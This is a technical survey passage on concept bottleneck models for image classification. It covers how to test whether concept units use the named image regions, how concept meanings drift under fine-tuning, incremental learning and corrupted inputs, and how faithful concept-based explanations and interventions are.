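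On CUB, the choice of attribution method can double the same model's pointing game score, and it also changes which model scores best. The model of Almudévar and colleagues has the lowest score under Grad-CAM but ties for the highest under input × gradient. Across the six models, the two methods' rankings have a correlation of −0.03. The pointing game is therefore a poor way to choose between models with close scores.

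The CUB scores may also be too high. The dataset outlines whole birds but marks their parts only as points. If the outlines served as the labelled regions, heatmap activation on the wing would raise the score of a "red beak" unit.

### Exchanging one attribute

A more direct test changes the beak and leaves the rest of the bird unchanged. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 synthetic photographs for this purpose. Each shows one of 33 CUB species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

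Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, their program averaged the two images wherever the generator's predictions for them were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the jay. It then gradually separated the images and discarded the second. For each combination of species and attribute, a question-answering model kept the best 50 of 500 images, and people checked samples.

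The test asks whether the unit for the inserted attribute detects it and whether the unit for the removed attribute still reports it.

| Who or what judged the images | Inserted attribute detected | Removed attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 3% |
| CBM, independent training, species labels | 41% | 48% |
| CBM, joint training, species labels | 34% | 46% |
| CBM, independent training, labels for each photograph | 33% | 26% |
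| CBM, joint training, labels for each photograph | 27% | 33% |
| Six models in *CBM-Bench* | 28–34% | 39–50% |

Both papers compare the detection rates with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This is a little unfair, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a unit that needs strong evidence to output "present" will often output "absent". Comparing the two columns is more informative. All the models trained on species labels reported the crown that had been removed more often than the one in the image, as one would expect if they recognise a blue jay and then output a blue jay's usual attributes.

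The synthetic look of the images probably isn't the main cause. Bader and colleagues used only species that an ordinary bird classifier identified without error in the generated images, and people had little trouble with the swapped attributes. The unusual combinations make the test hard, but the rest of the bird would not affect a unit that responds only to the crown.

CLIP has the same weakness, consistent with its high scores for absent concepts. Bader and colleagues had it choose the best match from each group of attributes, such as all crown colours. The larger of two CLIP models chose the inserted attribute 46% of the time and the removed one 27% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. A label-free CBM's targets therefore already contain the error. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, where each unit makes a separate yes-or-no prediction.

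The models in the table learned from human labels and still had this problem, so replacing CLIP's targets with human labels would not solve it by itself. Training on labels for each photograph made the units less likely to predict the removed attribute, but no better at detecting the inserted one. CUB's labels for individual photographs are noisy, so this result doesn't show whether more accurate labels would be enough.

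### Training on regions

A dataset with reliable labels for individual photographs suggests that they aren't. The dataset appears in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents the evidence-aligned CBM, a model that learns from outlines of the named parts as well as concept labels.

CLIP's image encoder supplies a list of features F(p) for each patch p in a 16 × 16 grid. The concept unit assigns every patch a value and averages the values:

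e(p) = w · F(p) + b, concept score = average of e(p) over all patches.

The values e(p) form a map that adds up exactly to the score, so dividing the score among the patches requires no separate heat-map method. Three additional losses use the outlines.

- The matching loss trains the features inside the outline to resemble the weights of the right concept more than those of other concepts.
- The grounding loss rewards positive values inside the outline and penalises them outside it.
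- The perturbation loss blurs the named part in one copy of the photograph and other areas of similar size in further copies. It rewards the unit if its score drops more when the named part is blurred.

The perturbation loss is necessary because a patch's features also contain information from other patches. A unit's heatmap can be entirely on the beak while the features there encode the colour of the crest.

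Yan and colleagues evaluate the model with a hit rate and a removal test. The hit rate is the share of cases in which a window around the hottest point touches the named part. For the removal test, they cover the named part and, separately, a similar area elsewhere on the object, then count how often covering the named part lowers the score more. This would happen about half the time if the part had no special importance. The table gives the results without region losses, with matching and grounding, and with all three losses.

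| Dataset | Hit rate: none / two / three losses | Removal test: none / two / three losses |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 18% / 98% / 98% | 66% / 67% / 96% |
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 40% / 83% / 84% | 57% / 61% / 78% |
| Pascal-Part | 36% / 89% / 90% | 78% / 80% / 94% |
| FunnyBirds (computer-generated birds) | 33% / 100% / 100% | 93% / 94% / 96% |

On CUB, the first two losses moved nearly every heat map onto the right part, but the scores depended on that part barely more than before. Only the perturbation loss increased this dependence much. A well-placed heat map is therefore weak evidence that the unit uses the part.

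FunnyBirds shows that a misplaced map is also weak evidence. Without region losses, two thirds of the maps missed the named part, yet covering that part had the larger effect in 93% of cases. The birds in this dataset are built from exchangeable parts, and some training images lack a part, so a unit can't easily infer one part from the others. Researchers who find low pointing scores, like those in *CBM-Bench*, should run a removal or exchange test before concluding that a unit ignores the named part.

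The labels in PACO-LVIS are accurate because annotators verified which parts of each object are visible in the photo, and the units predicted those parts well. Even so, without region losses, covering the named part had the larger effect in only 57% of cases.

The hit rate is lenient because the window covers 16% of the image. On CUB, the label-free CBM's hit rate was 34% and VLG-CBM's was 22%, even though VLG-CBM learns from a detector's boxes. VLG-CBM's labels and cropped training images don't require a unit to use the right region of a full photograph.

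Outlines take a lot of work to draw, but a few may be enough. With outlines for only 5% of the training images, or 200 photographs, the evidence-aligned CBM's hit rate on CUB was 82%. But the region losses did not make its concept predictions on CUB more accurate. A "red beak" unit and a "yellow beak" unit are trained on the same region, so they can learn where the beak is from the outlines but must learn its colour from the labels.

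Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (*SL-CBM*, 2026) try to improve localisation without outlines. Their model also computes a map for each concept, then combines the maps with similarity scores for the whole image. An entropy loss encourages each position to support only a few concepts, but it does not indicate which position is right. On RIVAL-10, a set of everyday photographs with outlined attributes, 44.6% of the highlighted area lay inside the right region, compared with 39.3% for the model of Selvaraj and colleagues. But the overlap (IoU), which also penalises missing part of the region, was slightly lower (16.2% against 17.1%). In Yan and colleagues' comparison, SL-CBM's hit rate on CUB was 24%.

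*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (CVPR 2026) presents an object-aware CBM that deals with evidence from the wrong object. A concept such as "head: streamlined front profile" could fit a fish or the person holding it. The model represents each concept as a part and an attribute, and groups image regions into objects so that it can suppress the irrelevant ones. This should help with the fish, but it would not by itself stop a unit for a cardinal's crest from looking at the beak, because both belong to the same object.

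*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) separates the parts by design. The model computes one list of features for each body part, and a wing-colour unit receives only the wing's list, so training can't give it access to the beak's list. However, the wing's features may still contain information about the beak, so the design doesn't guarantee that the unit depends only on the wing's pixels.

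The developer of a label-free CBM can run a small removal test without retraining anything. On a few dozen photographs of birds with red beaks, they cover the beak in one copy and an equally large area elsewhere on the bird in another, then compare the drops in the "red beak" score. Recolouring the beak in an image editor tests whether the score depends on the beak's colour as well as its location.

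### When the surroundings are good evidence

Raman and colleagues argue that a concept unit should use only the region needed to determine its concept, even if other regions would make it more accurate. For some concepts, that region is larger than the part named in the concept. One of CUB's attributes is a bill about as long as the head, and judging it requires seeing both. For a bird's overall size or a concept like "a road", the deciding evidence may be in the surroundings. The pointing game would penalise a unit for using the head to judge the bill's length, so the auditor has to decide what the region includes before measuring.

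A beak hidden behind a leaf is a harder case. A birder who recognises a cardinal by its crest will say that it has a red beak, and will almost always be right. Whether a unit should do the same depends on whether its "red beak" score is supposed to mean that the bird has a red beak, for which the crest is good evidence, or that the photograph shows one, for which the crest is no evidence. CUB's species labels fit the first meaning, but most readers of an explanation would assume the second.

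Inferring a concept from context also makes an explanation circular. If the model recognises a cardinal, infers a red beak and then uses the beak to explain the prediction "cardinal", the beak is not independent evidence. The same problem can make a diagnosis seem better supported than it is. Suppose a model grading knee x-rays reports both bone spurs and a narrowed joint, but its "bone spurs" unit responds mainly to the narrowing. A doctor would count the same finding twice.

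Accuracy can still be a good reason to keep such a unit, for example in a bird survey that only needs the species. The developer can then rename it "species with a red beak" so nobody mistakes its score for an observation of the beak.

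## Keeping concept meanings stable when the model or the data change

A "red beak" unit that passes every test today may fail next year, after the developer adds new species or the survey buys new cameras. In work on CBMs, concept drift means that a unit has come to respond to something different but kept its name. The term's older meaning in machine learning is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct labels. For example, if ornithologists split one species into two, some photographs need a new label, but every concept unit may still be right and only the final classifier out of date.

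A unit's score on an image x is w · f(x), where w is the unit's weights and f(x) is the backbone's features. Training compares this score with CLIP's score for the same image. A unit can lose its meaning in four ways, which differ in what changes.

| Cause | What moves | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The task loss trains the units along with the classifier | The unit's weights | CLIP's scores, the images |
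| Fine-tuning changes the backbone under a fixed concept layer | The features that the unit receives | The unit's weights, CLIP's scores, the images |
| The model learns new classes in sequence | The training images, and with them the unit's weights | CLIP's score for any given image |
| Users apply the model to different images | The input | The unit, the backbone and CLIP |

In the last case, the unit still computes the same function, so strictly speaking it hasn't drifted. But its score may no longer track the concept, which would mislead someone reading the explanation just as much as drift would.

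### How the task loss pulls a unit off its target

Joint training minimises

L = L(task) + λ L(consistency),

where λ is the weight of the consistency loss. Suppose a branch hides a cardinal's crest, and CLIP correctly gives the photograph a target of 0 for "crest". The classifier would benefit most from a score of 1, which would mark the bird as a cardinal. If both losses are squared errors and training can set the score s freely, the total is

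L(s) = (s − 1)² + λs².

Its derivative, 2(s − 1) + 2λs, is zero at s = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Best score | Consistency loss, s² |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

As λ falls, the score moves from CLIP's target towards the value that minimizes the task loss. No finite λ keeps it exactly on target. The first row also shows that the score can change noticeably while the consistency loss stays small, because a squared error is almost flat near its minimum. With the cubed cosine, the task loss can even shift or stretch all of a unit's scores without changing the consistency loss.

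Moving the score away from CLIP's target would improve it if the crest were visible and CLIP had wrongly given it a 0. But the task loss would raise the score whether or not the crest is visible, because a higher score helps identify the species.

The label-free CBM avoids this problem by training and freezing the concept layer before fitting the classifier. In the example, the score stays at 0 and the classifier has to use other evidence. But freezing protects only against the task loss. The classifier can still use any class information that the unit has already copied from CLIP.

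### Fine-tuning the backbone or CLIP

Freezing the concept layer does not keep concept meanings stable if the features beneath it change. Suppose the "crest" unit uses only the first feature and the "red belly" unit only the second. If fine-tuning swapped the two features, a refitted classifier would be just as accurate, but each unit would respond to the other's concept.

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, studied a similar problem in CLIP. They fine-tuned its image encoder on one dataset and tested whether a newly fitted linear classifier could still recognise the classes of other datasets. Fine-tuning on satellite images almost always lowered accuracy on the other datasets. They call this drop concept forgetting, although the "concepts" are the classes of those datasets.

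They used a newly fitted classifier because fine-tuning the image encoder alone can break its alignment with the text encoder. CLIP's usual classification by class names may then fail even though the image features still separate the classes. A fixed concept layer can fail in the same way. A developer can check whether the features still contain a concept by fitting a new linear unit to a few labelled images. If the unit works, the information is still there and retraining the concept layer should help. If it doesn't, the backbone may have lost the concept.

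Mukhoti and colleagues reduce forgetting by adding a penalty to the task loss, much like the consistency term in joint training. The penalty measures how far the features have moved from those of the original model. It worked better than penalising changes in the model's weights, and it had to cover several internal layers as well as the last one. For a concept unit, small feature changes guarantee small score changes, because

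|w · f′(x) − w · f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖,

where f′ is the fine-tuned backbone. The guarantee covers only images on which the features have in fact stayed close.

Fine-tuning the copy of CLIP that supplies the targets is more dangerous, because the target can then move towards the unit. Let the target t in the crest example change too:

L(s, t) = (s − 1)² + λ(s − t)².

The minimum is at s = t = 1 for every λ, where the unit agrees perfectly with CLIP but both are wrong. Adding a penalty of t² to hold the target near its original value helps only partly. With λ = 9, the score settles at 0.53 and the target at 0.47. The consistency loss is then about 0.003, lower than the 0.01 with a fixed target, even though the score is five times as far from the correct value. A developer who wants to fine-tune CLIP should therefore compute the targets with a separate, unchanged copy.

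### Learning new classes in sequence

Some projects receive their classes in phases and can't keep the old images, perhaps for privacy reasons. If a bird classifier learns songbirds first and ducks later, retraining its "crest" unit on ducks alone fits the unit to how CLIP's crest scores differ among ducks. CLIP's scores for the songbirds stay the same, but the unit is no longer trained to match them.

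The CI-CBM of Javadi and colleagues adds a second term to the label-free CBM's loss:

L = −Σ sim(new unit, CLIP target) − β Σ sim(new unit, old unit).

The first sum covers all concepts, and the second covers only those the model already had. Before each update, the program records the old units' scores on the new images. The second term rewards the updated units for reproducing those scores, again measured by the cubed cosine. Javadi and colleagues set β to 1.

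To measure the effect, they compared each unit's scores on test images with CLIP's scores for every concept, and checked whether the unit's own concept was among the five best matches. The table shows the results after training in 20 phases, with and without the second term.

| Dataset | Average accuracy over the phases | Own concept in CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.6% / 67.8% | 68.8% / 71.8% |
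| TinyImageNet | 48.2% / 48.5% | 61.4% / 66.5% |
| ImageNet-Subset | 66.1% / 66.9% | 23.6% / 57.7% |

On ImageNet-Subset, the match with CLIP more than doubled while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Drift in the concept units barely affects accuracy because the classifier is refitted after every phase and can adapt to whatever the units now measure. CI-CBM does this refitting without images of the old classes. It stores each class's average features. To stand in for an old class, it takes images of the most similar new class and shifts their features by the difference between the two classes' averages. It then passes these substitutes through the current concept layer and trains the classifier on the resulting scores. Without the substitutes, accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten phases dropped from 68.8% to 26.3%.

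The second term compares old and new units only on the new images, so it doesn't directly constrain their scores on songbirds. It also preserves any mistakes in the old units. With an average of 57.7%, many units still don't have their own concept among the five best matches, though some of these may never have learned it. The average includes units added in late phases, which had only three new classes to learn from.

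Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, address the late units. If "webbed feet" joins the list when the geese arrive, the duck photographs that could have taught it are already gone. Their RetroCBM keeps two tables of averages from which it can reconstruct what those photographs would have contributed:

A = average of f(x) f(x)ᵀ and B = average of f(x) u(x)ᵀ,

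where u(x) is the image embedding from the vision-language model. The model's score for a concept is u(x) · e, where e is the concept's text embedding. The product B e is therefore the average of the features multiplied by the concept's scores, even if nobody had thought of the concept when the images were available. The unit's weights are

w = (A + ρI)⁻¹ B e,

where ρ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This is exactly the solution of a squared-error regression on all images seen so far, with every class weighted equally. Old units still change when new classes arrive, but the result doesn't depend on the order of the classes. The method requires frozen encoders, because fine-tuning either one would make the stored averages obsolete.

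For concepts added late on CUB, Ji and colleagues took the 10% of old-class test images that the vision-language model ranked highest for each concept and counted how many the concept's unit also ranked in its top 10%. The overlap was 48.5% for RetroCBM, the same as for a model that had kept all the images, and 23.0% for CI-CBM. Chance would give 10%. RetroCBM was also more accurate than CI-CBM in all 16 combinations of dataset and number of phases.

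The language-guided CBM that Yu and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025 also creates substitute features for old classes. Javadi and colleagues describe it as running on a frozen CLIP backbone, which rules out drift from fine-tuning. They report 85.4% accuracy on CUB in ten phases for this model and 88.0% for CI-CBM. Accuracy doesn't measure whether either model's units kept their meanings.

Most of the evidence on concept meanings depends on vision-language models. Javadi and colleagues at least used different models for training and evaluation, SigLIP for the first and CLIP for the second. RetroCBM's recall figures use the same kind of scores that its units were trained to predict. Both measures can show that a unit has stopped agreeing with a vision-language model, but not whether it represented the intended concept to begin with.

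Ji and colleagues also used human labels for newly added colour attributes on CUB. They compared units trained only on the latest images with units that also used the stored averages. The averages raised the AUC within species from 0.490 to 0.532, but 0.5 is chance, so the units still hardly detect whether a particular bird shows the colour.

Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid this dependence in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* by using human concept labels. Their method, CONCIL, also updates the units by solving regressions exactly, which is meant to match a model trained on all the data at once. But once the earlier images have been discarded, nobody can label them for a concept added later, such as "webbed feet".

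### Using the model on corrupted images

Even a model that nobody updates will receive new kinds of images. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, ran three frozen CBMs on clean photographs and on copies with ten kinds of damage, including noise, fog and missing lines of pixels. All three used CLIP's image encoder as the backbone. The table gives the label-free CBM's averages at the highest of five severities.

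| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of clean and damaged embeddings | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Images whose highest-scoring concept changed | 83% | 94% |
| Rank correlation of all concept scores | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy, clean / damaged | 75% / 35% | 75% / 23% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's embedding keeps its direction while the concept scores change order almost completely. The contrast is probably less sharp, because a cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, and CLIP gives even unrelated photographs similarities well above zero. With 4,589 concepts for ImageNet, many of them close in meaning, a small change can also replace the top-scoring one.

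Still, standardising magnifies small changes. The effect is strongest in DCBM, a model whose concepts are clusters of image crops. In one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's raw score by 0.00008. The score's usual spread is 0.00003, so the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted an egret. A monitor tracking the overall size of DCBM's raw scores would have registered almost no change, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking the ranking.

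A changed ranking can be correct. If the "crest" score is supposed to describe what the photograph shows, it should fall when fog hides the crest. To identify errors, someone has to check which concepts are still visible.

Some concepts' scores change much more than others when images are damaged. Zhang and colleagues averaged each concept's absolute change in score over all kinds and severities of damage, removed the concepts with the largest averages and refitted the classifier. For the label-free CBM on CUB, keeping 206 of 329 concepts raised accuracy on moderately damaged images by 3.2 points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.4. Keeping 206 random concepts lowered both accuracies. Removing the least stable concepts makes the model somewhat more robust, but stability alone is a poor reason to trust a unit, because a unit that gave every image the same score would be perfectly stable.

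### Adapting the model to new surroundings

In the Waterbirds dataset, the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the test photographs reverse the backgrounds. Even if a "water" unit identified water correctly in every photograph, a classifier that learned to associate water with waterbirds would fail on the test photographs. This resembles the older kind of concept drift, because the relation between the classifier's inputs and the class changes.

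In *CONDA*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025) try to repair such failures using unlabelled test images. Two classifiers based on the backbone first guess each image's class. One compares the image with the class names, as CLIP does, and the other is a linear classifier trained on the original data. The more confident guess becomes the image's provisional label. CONDA then adapts the CBM in three steps.

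1. It adjusts the concept units so that each class's scores resemble those recorded during training.
2. It refits the final classifier to the provisional labels.
3. It adds a few new concept units to supply information that the old list lacks.

The table gives the accuracy on the changed images.

| Dataset | Class-name classifier | Linear classifier | Label-free CBM, before | Label-free CBM, after |
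|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 84.1% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9% | 55.3% | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 46.2% | 62.7% |
| Metashift (cats and dogs in new settings) | 94.7% | 80.4% | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | 84.6% | 93.7% | 91.8% | 93.2% |

On Waterbirds, the label-free CBM was 98.8% accurate before the backgrounds changed, so CONDA recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy. In every row, the adapted model ends up close to the better of the two classifiers that supplied the provisional labels, which suggests that it mostly learns to imitate them. Imitating them is a disadvantage if the CBM was already more accurate. On corrupted CIFAR-10, another type of CBM fell from 89.8% to 85.1% after adaptation.

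The first step can cause concept drift. On Waterbirds, the training records show high "water" scores for waterbirds, but the test photographs show these birds on land. Making the test scores resemble the training records would therefore give high "water" scores to photographs without water. Choi and colleagues found that this step had little effect on such changes and that refitting the classifier helped most. Refitting the classifier alone would also leave the units' meanings unchanged.

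CONDA names the new units by comparing their scores with CLIP's, and accepts a name if the plain cosine exceeds 0.8. This is a weak test, because the plain cosine between CLIP's scores for two different concepts can also be close to 1. On Waterbirds, three of the five new units were named after feathers, wings and a beak, but someone would have to check by hand whether the units respond to those parts.

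### Learning concepts from a different dataset

Many developers learn concepts from a separate labelled collection and then apply them to their own images. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a dataset of simple shapes. They trained concept units with correct labels on abstract patterns, then used them to classify images of single objects.

The units were 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% on the objects, where always answering "absent" would give 70%. The oracle classifier, which applies the correct rule to the concept scores, was 21% accurate. An ordinary classifier trained on the same scores was 100% accurate, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

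Concept accuracy alone would also have been misleading. Units trained on one set of images with several objects were 70% accurate on single objects, yet the oracle reached 99% using them. These units probably still ranked the concepts correctly and only needed new thresholds. The units trained on patterns had lost much of the ranking itself.

Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute such failures to covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct concept labels for any given image don't. They use a result from learning theory to bound the error on the new images:

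new error ≤ old error + ½d + Ω + λ(ideal).

Here d measures how much the backbone's features differ between the two sets of images, Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ(ideal) is the lowest combined error that any single unit can achieve on both sets.

To estimate d, the developer trains a classifier to tell from the backbone's features which set an image belongs to. If it makes a share ε of errors, then

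d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it errs on 10% of the images, d is 1.6 and the bound adds 0.8 to the old error. The bound then guarantees very little, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The estimate is more useful for ranking possible training sets. Across pairs of four Elements datasets, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the units' actual errors. It needs no concept labels for the new images, so a hospital could use it to compare several public collections before choosing one.

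The estimate can still mislead in both directions. A new camera might make the two sets easy to tell apart without affecting the "crest" unit. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ(ideal) as negligible because the same labelling rule is correct for both sets, but a linear unit may be unable to express that rule. The estimate also gives one figure for all concepts. For a unit trained on CLIP's scores, it doesn't measure how wrong the unit already was on the old images.

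### A monitoring procedure

To monitor individual units, the developer needs a fixed set of images with human concept labels that no version of the model trains on. About 50 images with each important concept and 50 without it are enough to start. They should include pairs from the same class that differ in the concept, such as a cardinal with a visible crest and one with a hidden crest. A developer who has to delete the training images can use public photographs instead.

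After every update, the developer runs the old and new versions on this set and compares each concept's AUC. With 50 images of each kind, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so small changes may be noise. Because both versions are run on the same images, resampling the images and recomputing the difference in AUC gives a more sensitive test. Testing 200 concepts at the usual 5% level will still produce about ten false alarms, so the developer should confirm any drop on a second labelled sample.

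The rank correlation between old and new scores requires no labels and can be computed on thousands of images. If it falls while the AUC stays steady, the unit may be using different evidence. Covering or recolouring the part that the concept names can show what the unit now depends on.

The fixed set can't reveal changes in the images users supply. To detect those changes, the developer should label a small sample of recent images every few months and score an untouched copy of CLIP on it as well.

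| AUC on the fixed set | AUC on recent images | CLIP's AUC on recent images | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Usually falls too | Steady | Undo the update, or retrain the unit on the current features |
| Steady | Falls | Steady | Retrain the unit on CLIP's scores for old and recent images |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | Retrain the unit with human labels |

If the AUC holds but accuracy falls, a new threshold may be enough to fix the displayed concept. Retraining the unit also requires refitting the final classifier, because its weights were fitted to the old scores.

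The developer should decide what will trigger action before looking at the results. One workable rule is to withdraw a concept from explanations when its AUC has dropped by more than 0.05 and the second sample confirms the drop, and to restore it once a retrained unit reaches the former AUC. The developer should rename a unit only if human labels show that it reliably tracks something else, including on images where the old and new names disagree. For example, before renaming a "red beak" unit "red crest", the developer should test it on birds that have only one of the two.

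## Using concept scores to explain or correct a prediction

Most people who use a finished CBM see its concept scores as reasons for a prediction. A birder might read that the model chose "cardinal" because of the crest, disagree, and change the "crest" score to see whether the prediction changes. The crest's contribution and the new prediction can both be calculated exactly, but they guarantee less about the bird and the original network than users may assume.

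### Adding up the contributions

Oikarinen and colleagues define a concept's contribution to a class as its standardised score multiplied by the class's weight for that concept. The class score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. Here is an invented example for one photograph.

| | Score | Cardinal: weight | Cardinal: contribution | Tanager: weight | Tanager: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
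| Red belly | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Black wings | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 | −0.64 |
| Crest | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | −0.3 | −0.60 |
| Constant | | | 0.10 | | 0.20 |
| Class score | | | 3.20 | | −0.14 |

The "black wings" score and the cardinal's weight for it are both negative, so their product is positive and raises the cardinal's score. An explanation would list this contribution as "NOT black wings". In one real example, the model identified a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" raised its confidence.

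Subtracting the tanager's contributions from the cardinal's shows why the model predicted the cardinal over the tanager. The crest accounts for 2.40 of the 3.34 difference and the wings for 1.04. The red belly accounts for none of it, although it makes the second-largest contribution to the cardinal's score.

A standardised score of 0 is the average for that concept across the training photographs, so each contribution measures how far this photograph differs from the average. If nearly all the training birds had crests, the same crest would score close to 0 and contribute almost nothing. The constant would make up the difference, so the class score would stay the same.

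The sum is exact only if the classifier receives nothing but the concept scores. Some CBMs add a side channel that passes other image features directly to the classifier, and the concept contributions then omit whatever the side channel adds to the prediction. Koh and colleagues also warn that the side channel may contain information about a concept, so a user can't cleanly change that concept alone.

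A list of the largest contributions can also omit much of what produced a prediction. In the label-free CBM, the top five concepts often account for 60% to 70% of a decision when the classifier is sparse, but only a few percent without the sparsity penalty. For one photograph of a poodle, nearly all of the class score of 25.29 came from features combined into one bar, labelled "Sum of 4512 other features".

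The calculation does not use the concept names. Testing whether a name matches what its score measures requires human labels or edited images, and the result for one concept is weak evidence about another. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks regions of medical images and measures how the concept responses change. A system based on MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, often gave more reliable explanations for lesions, while one based on a vision-language model was particularly consistent for vessels. The paper recommends auditing each concept separately, even if it is easy to understand.

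### Explaining the CBM or the original network

The concept contributions add up to the CBM's class score. They may not explain the predictions of the network that supplied the backbone (a property called backbone fidelity), even if the CBM and that network have similar accuracy.

On ImageNet, the original ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of the images correctly and the label-free CBM 71.95%. If their errors overlapped as little as possible, both would be right on

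76.13 + 71.95 − 100 = 48.08%

of the images, and on every other image exactly one of them would be right. They would then agree on only 48.08% of the images. At the other extreme, the CBM would be right only where the original was right, and the two would give the same wrong answer wherever both were wrong. They would still disagree on the 4.18% of images that separate their accuracies, so they would agree on 95.82%. The real figure is probably in the upper part of this range because the models share a backbone, but the accuracies alone can't show that.

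A developer can measure the agreement by running both models on new images, including images that the original gets wrong. But even high agreement can be misleading, as Kumar and Ahuja show with a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of objects. They started from a perfect explanation, the network's own final-layer weights, and replaced the importance of each concept with a random number. The altered explanation still gave the network's predicted class on 97.5% of the images, but its ranking of all the classes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the network's.

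They therefore also compare the probabilities of all classes, using

distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the original network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the probability recomputed from the explanation. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. Suppose the original gives a photograph 50% for cardinal, 40% for tanager and 10% for crow, while the CBM gives 90%, 5% and 5%. Both predict a cardinal, but the distance is 0.40. An explanation of the CBM's confident answer would hide how close the original came to choosing the tanager.

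With the random importances, the average distance was 0.862. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven published methods that explain existing networks through automatically discovered concepts. One method matched the network's predicted class on 99.7% of images but had a distance of 0.384. The lowest distance was 0.195, and they conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the original network. They also compare the class scores before conversion to probabilities, because a close match on the top class can hide large errors in the others.

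For a label-free CBM built on a ResNet, there is a more direct check. The original network's final layer is linear, so its class scores are F f, where f contains the backbone's features. Leaving out the constants, the CBM's scores are V W f, and therefore

F f = V W f + (F − V W) f.

The last term is the part of the original network's score that the concepts don't account for. If it is close to zero on new images, the contributions also add up to approximately that score. Even then, they are only one of many ways to divide the score, since different sets of units can support the same prediction.

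To support a claim such as "the original network relies on the crest", the developer also has to change the image. The claim has some support if covering the crest lowers the cardinal score in both models by about the same amount and covering an equal area elsewhere doesn't. If only the CBM's score falls, the explanation applies only to the CBM.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* trains a concept model to reproduce CLIP's class probabilities. The paper describes its explanations as faithful to the decision process by construction, which is true of the new model's own decisions. On ImageNet classes used in training, the new model was 46.8% accurate and CLIP was 51.3% accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 4.5% of the images.

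Giving more weight to matching CLIP's probabilities can raise the model's accuracy to CLIP's, but it made the explanations worse. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a weight of 1 gave 69.9% accuracy on the training classes, and the explanations used concepts that suited the images. A weight of 100 gave 70.6%, the same as CLIP, but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations. According to the paper, this trade-off is expected because a larger weight lets the concept directions move further from the text embeddings that give them their names.

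### Correcting a concept score

In an intervention, a user replaces a concept score by hand and the classifier recomputes the prediction. This is simple if the scores are probabilities. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly detects dots in a photograph of unmarked skin. The user changes the score for "dots" from 1 to 0, and the classifier uses the new score.

Correcting concept scores can make predictions considerably more accurate. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays graded from 0 to 3, replacing the predicted values of two of the ten concepts with a radiologist's. The typical error in the grade fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But for a jointly trained model that gave the concept labels very little weight, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Its classifier had adapted to concept scores that didn't match the true concepts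 well, so the true values were unlike the inputs it was trained on.

If the classifier receives raw scores instead of probabilities, someone has to decide which scores mean "present" and "absent". For birds, Koh and colleagues used the unit's 95th percentile over the training images for "present" and the 5th for "absent". *Are They the Same Picture?* (2024) uses the same percentiles in a system for finding matching images. Koh and colleagues call their choice ad hoc and suspect it made corrections less effective. When they connected the classifier to probabilities instead, its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better.

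The label-free CBM has the same difficulty, and it has no probabilities to use instead, since neither CLIP's scores nor the consistency loss sets a threshold for "present". If the "crest" in the example above turns out to be a leaf behind the bird's head, the outcome of the correction depends on the number the user enters.

| New "crest" score | Cardinal | Tanager | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
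| 2.0 (unchanged) | 3.20 | −0.14 | Cardinal |
| 0 (average photograph) | 1.40 | 0.46 | Cardinal |
| −0.7 | 0.77 | 0.67 | Cardinal |
| −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Tanager |

Entering 0 sets the bird's crest score to the average over the training photographs. That is close to "absent" if crests are rare, but if half of the birds have them, it is between "absent" and "present".

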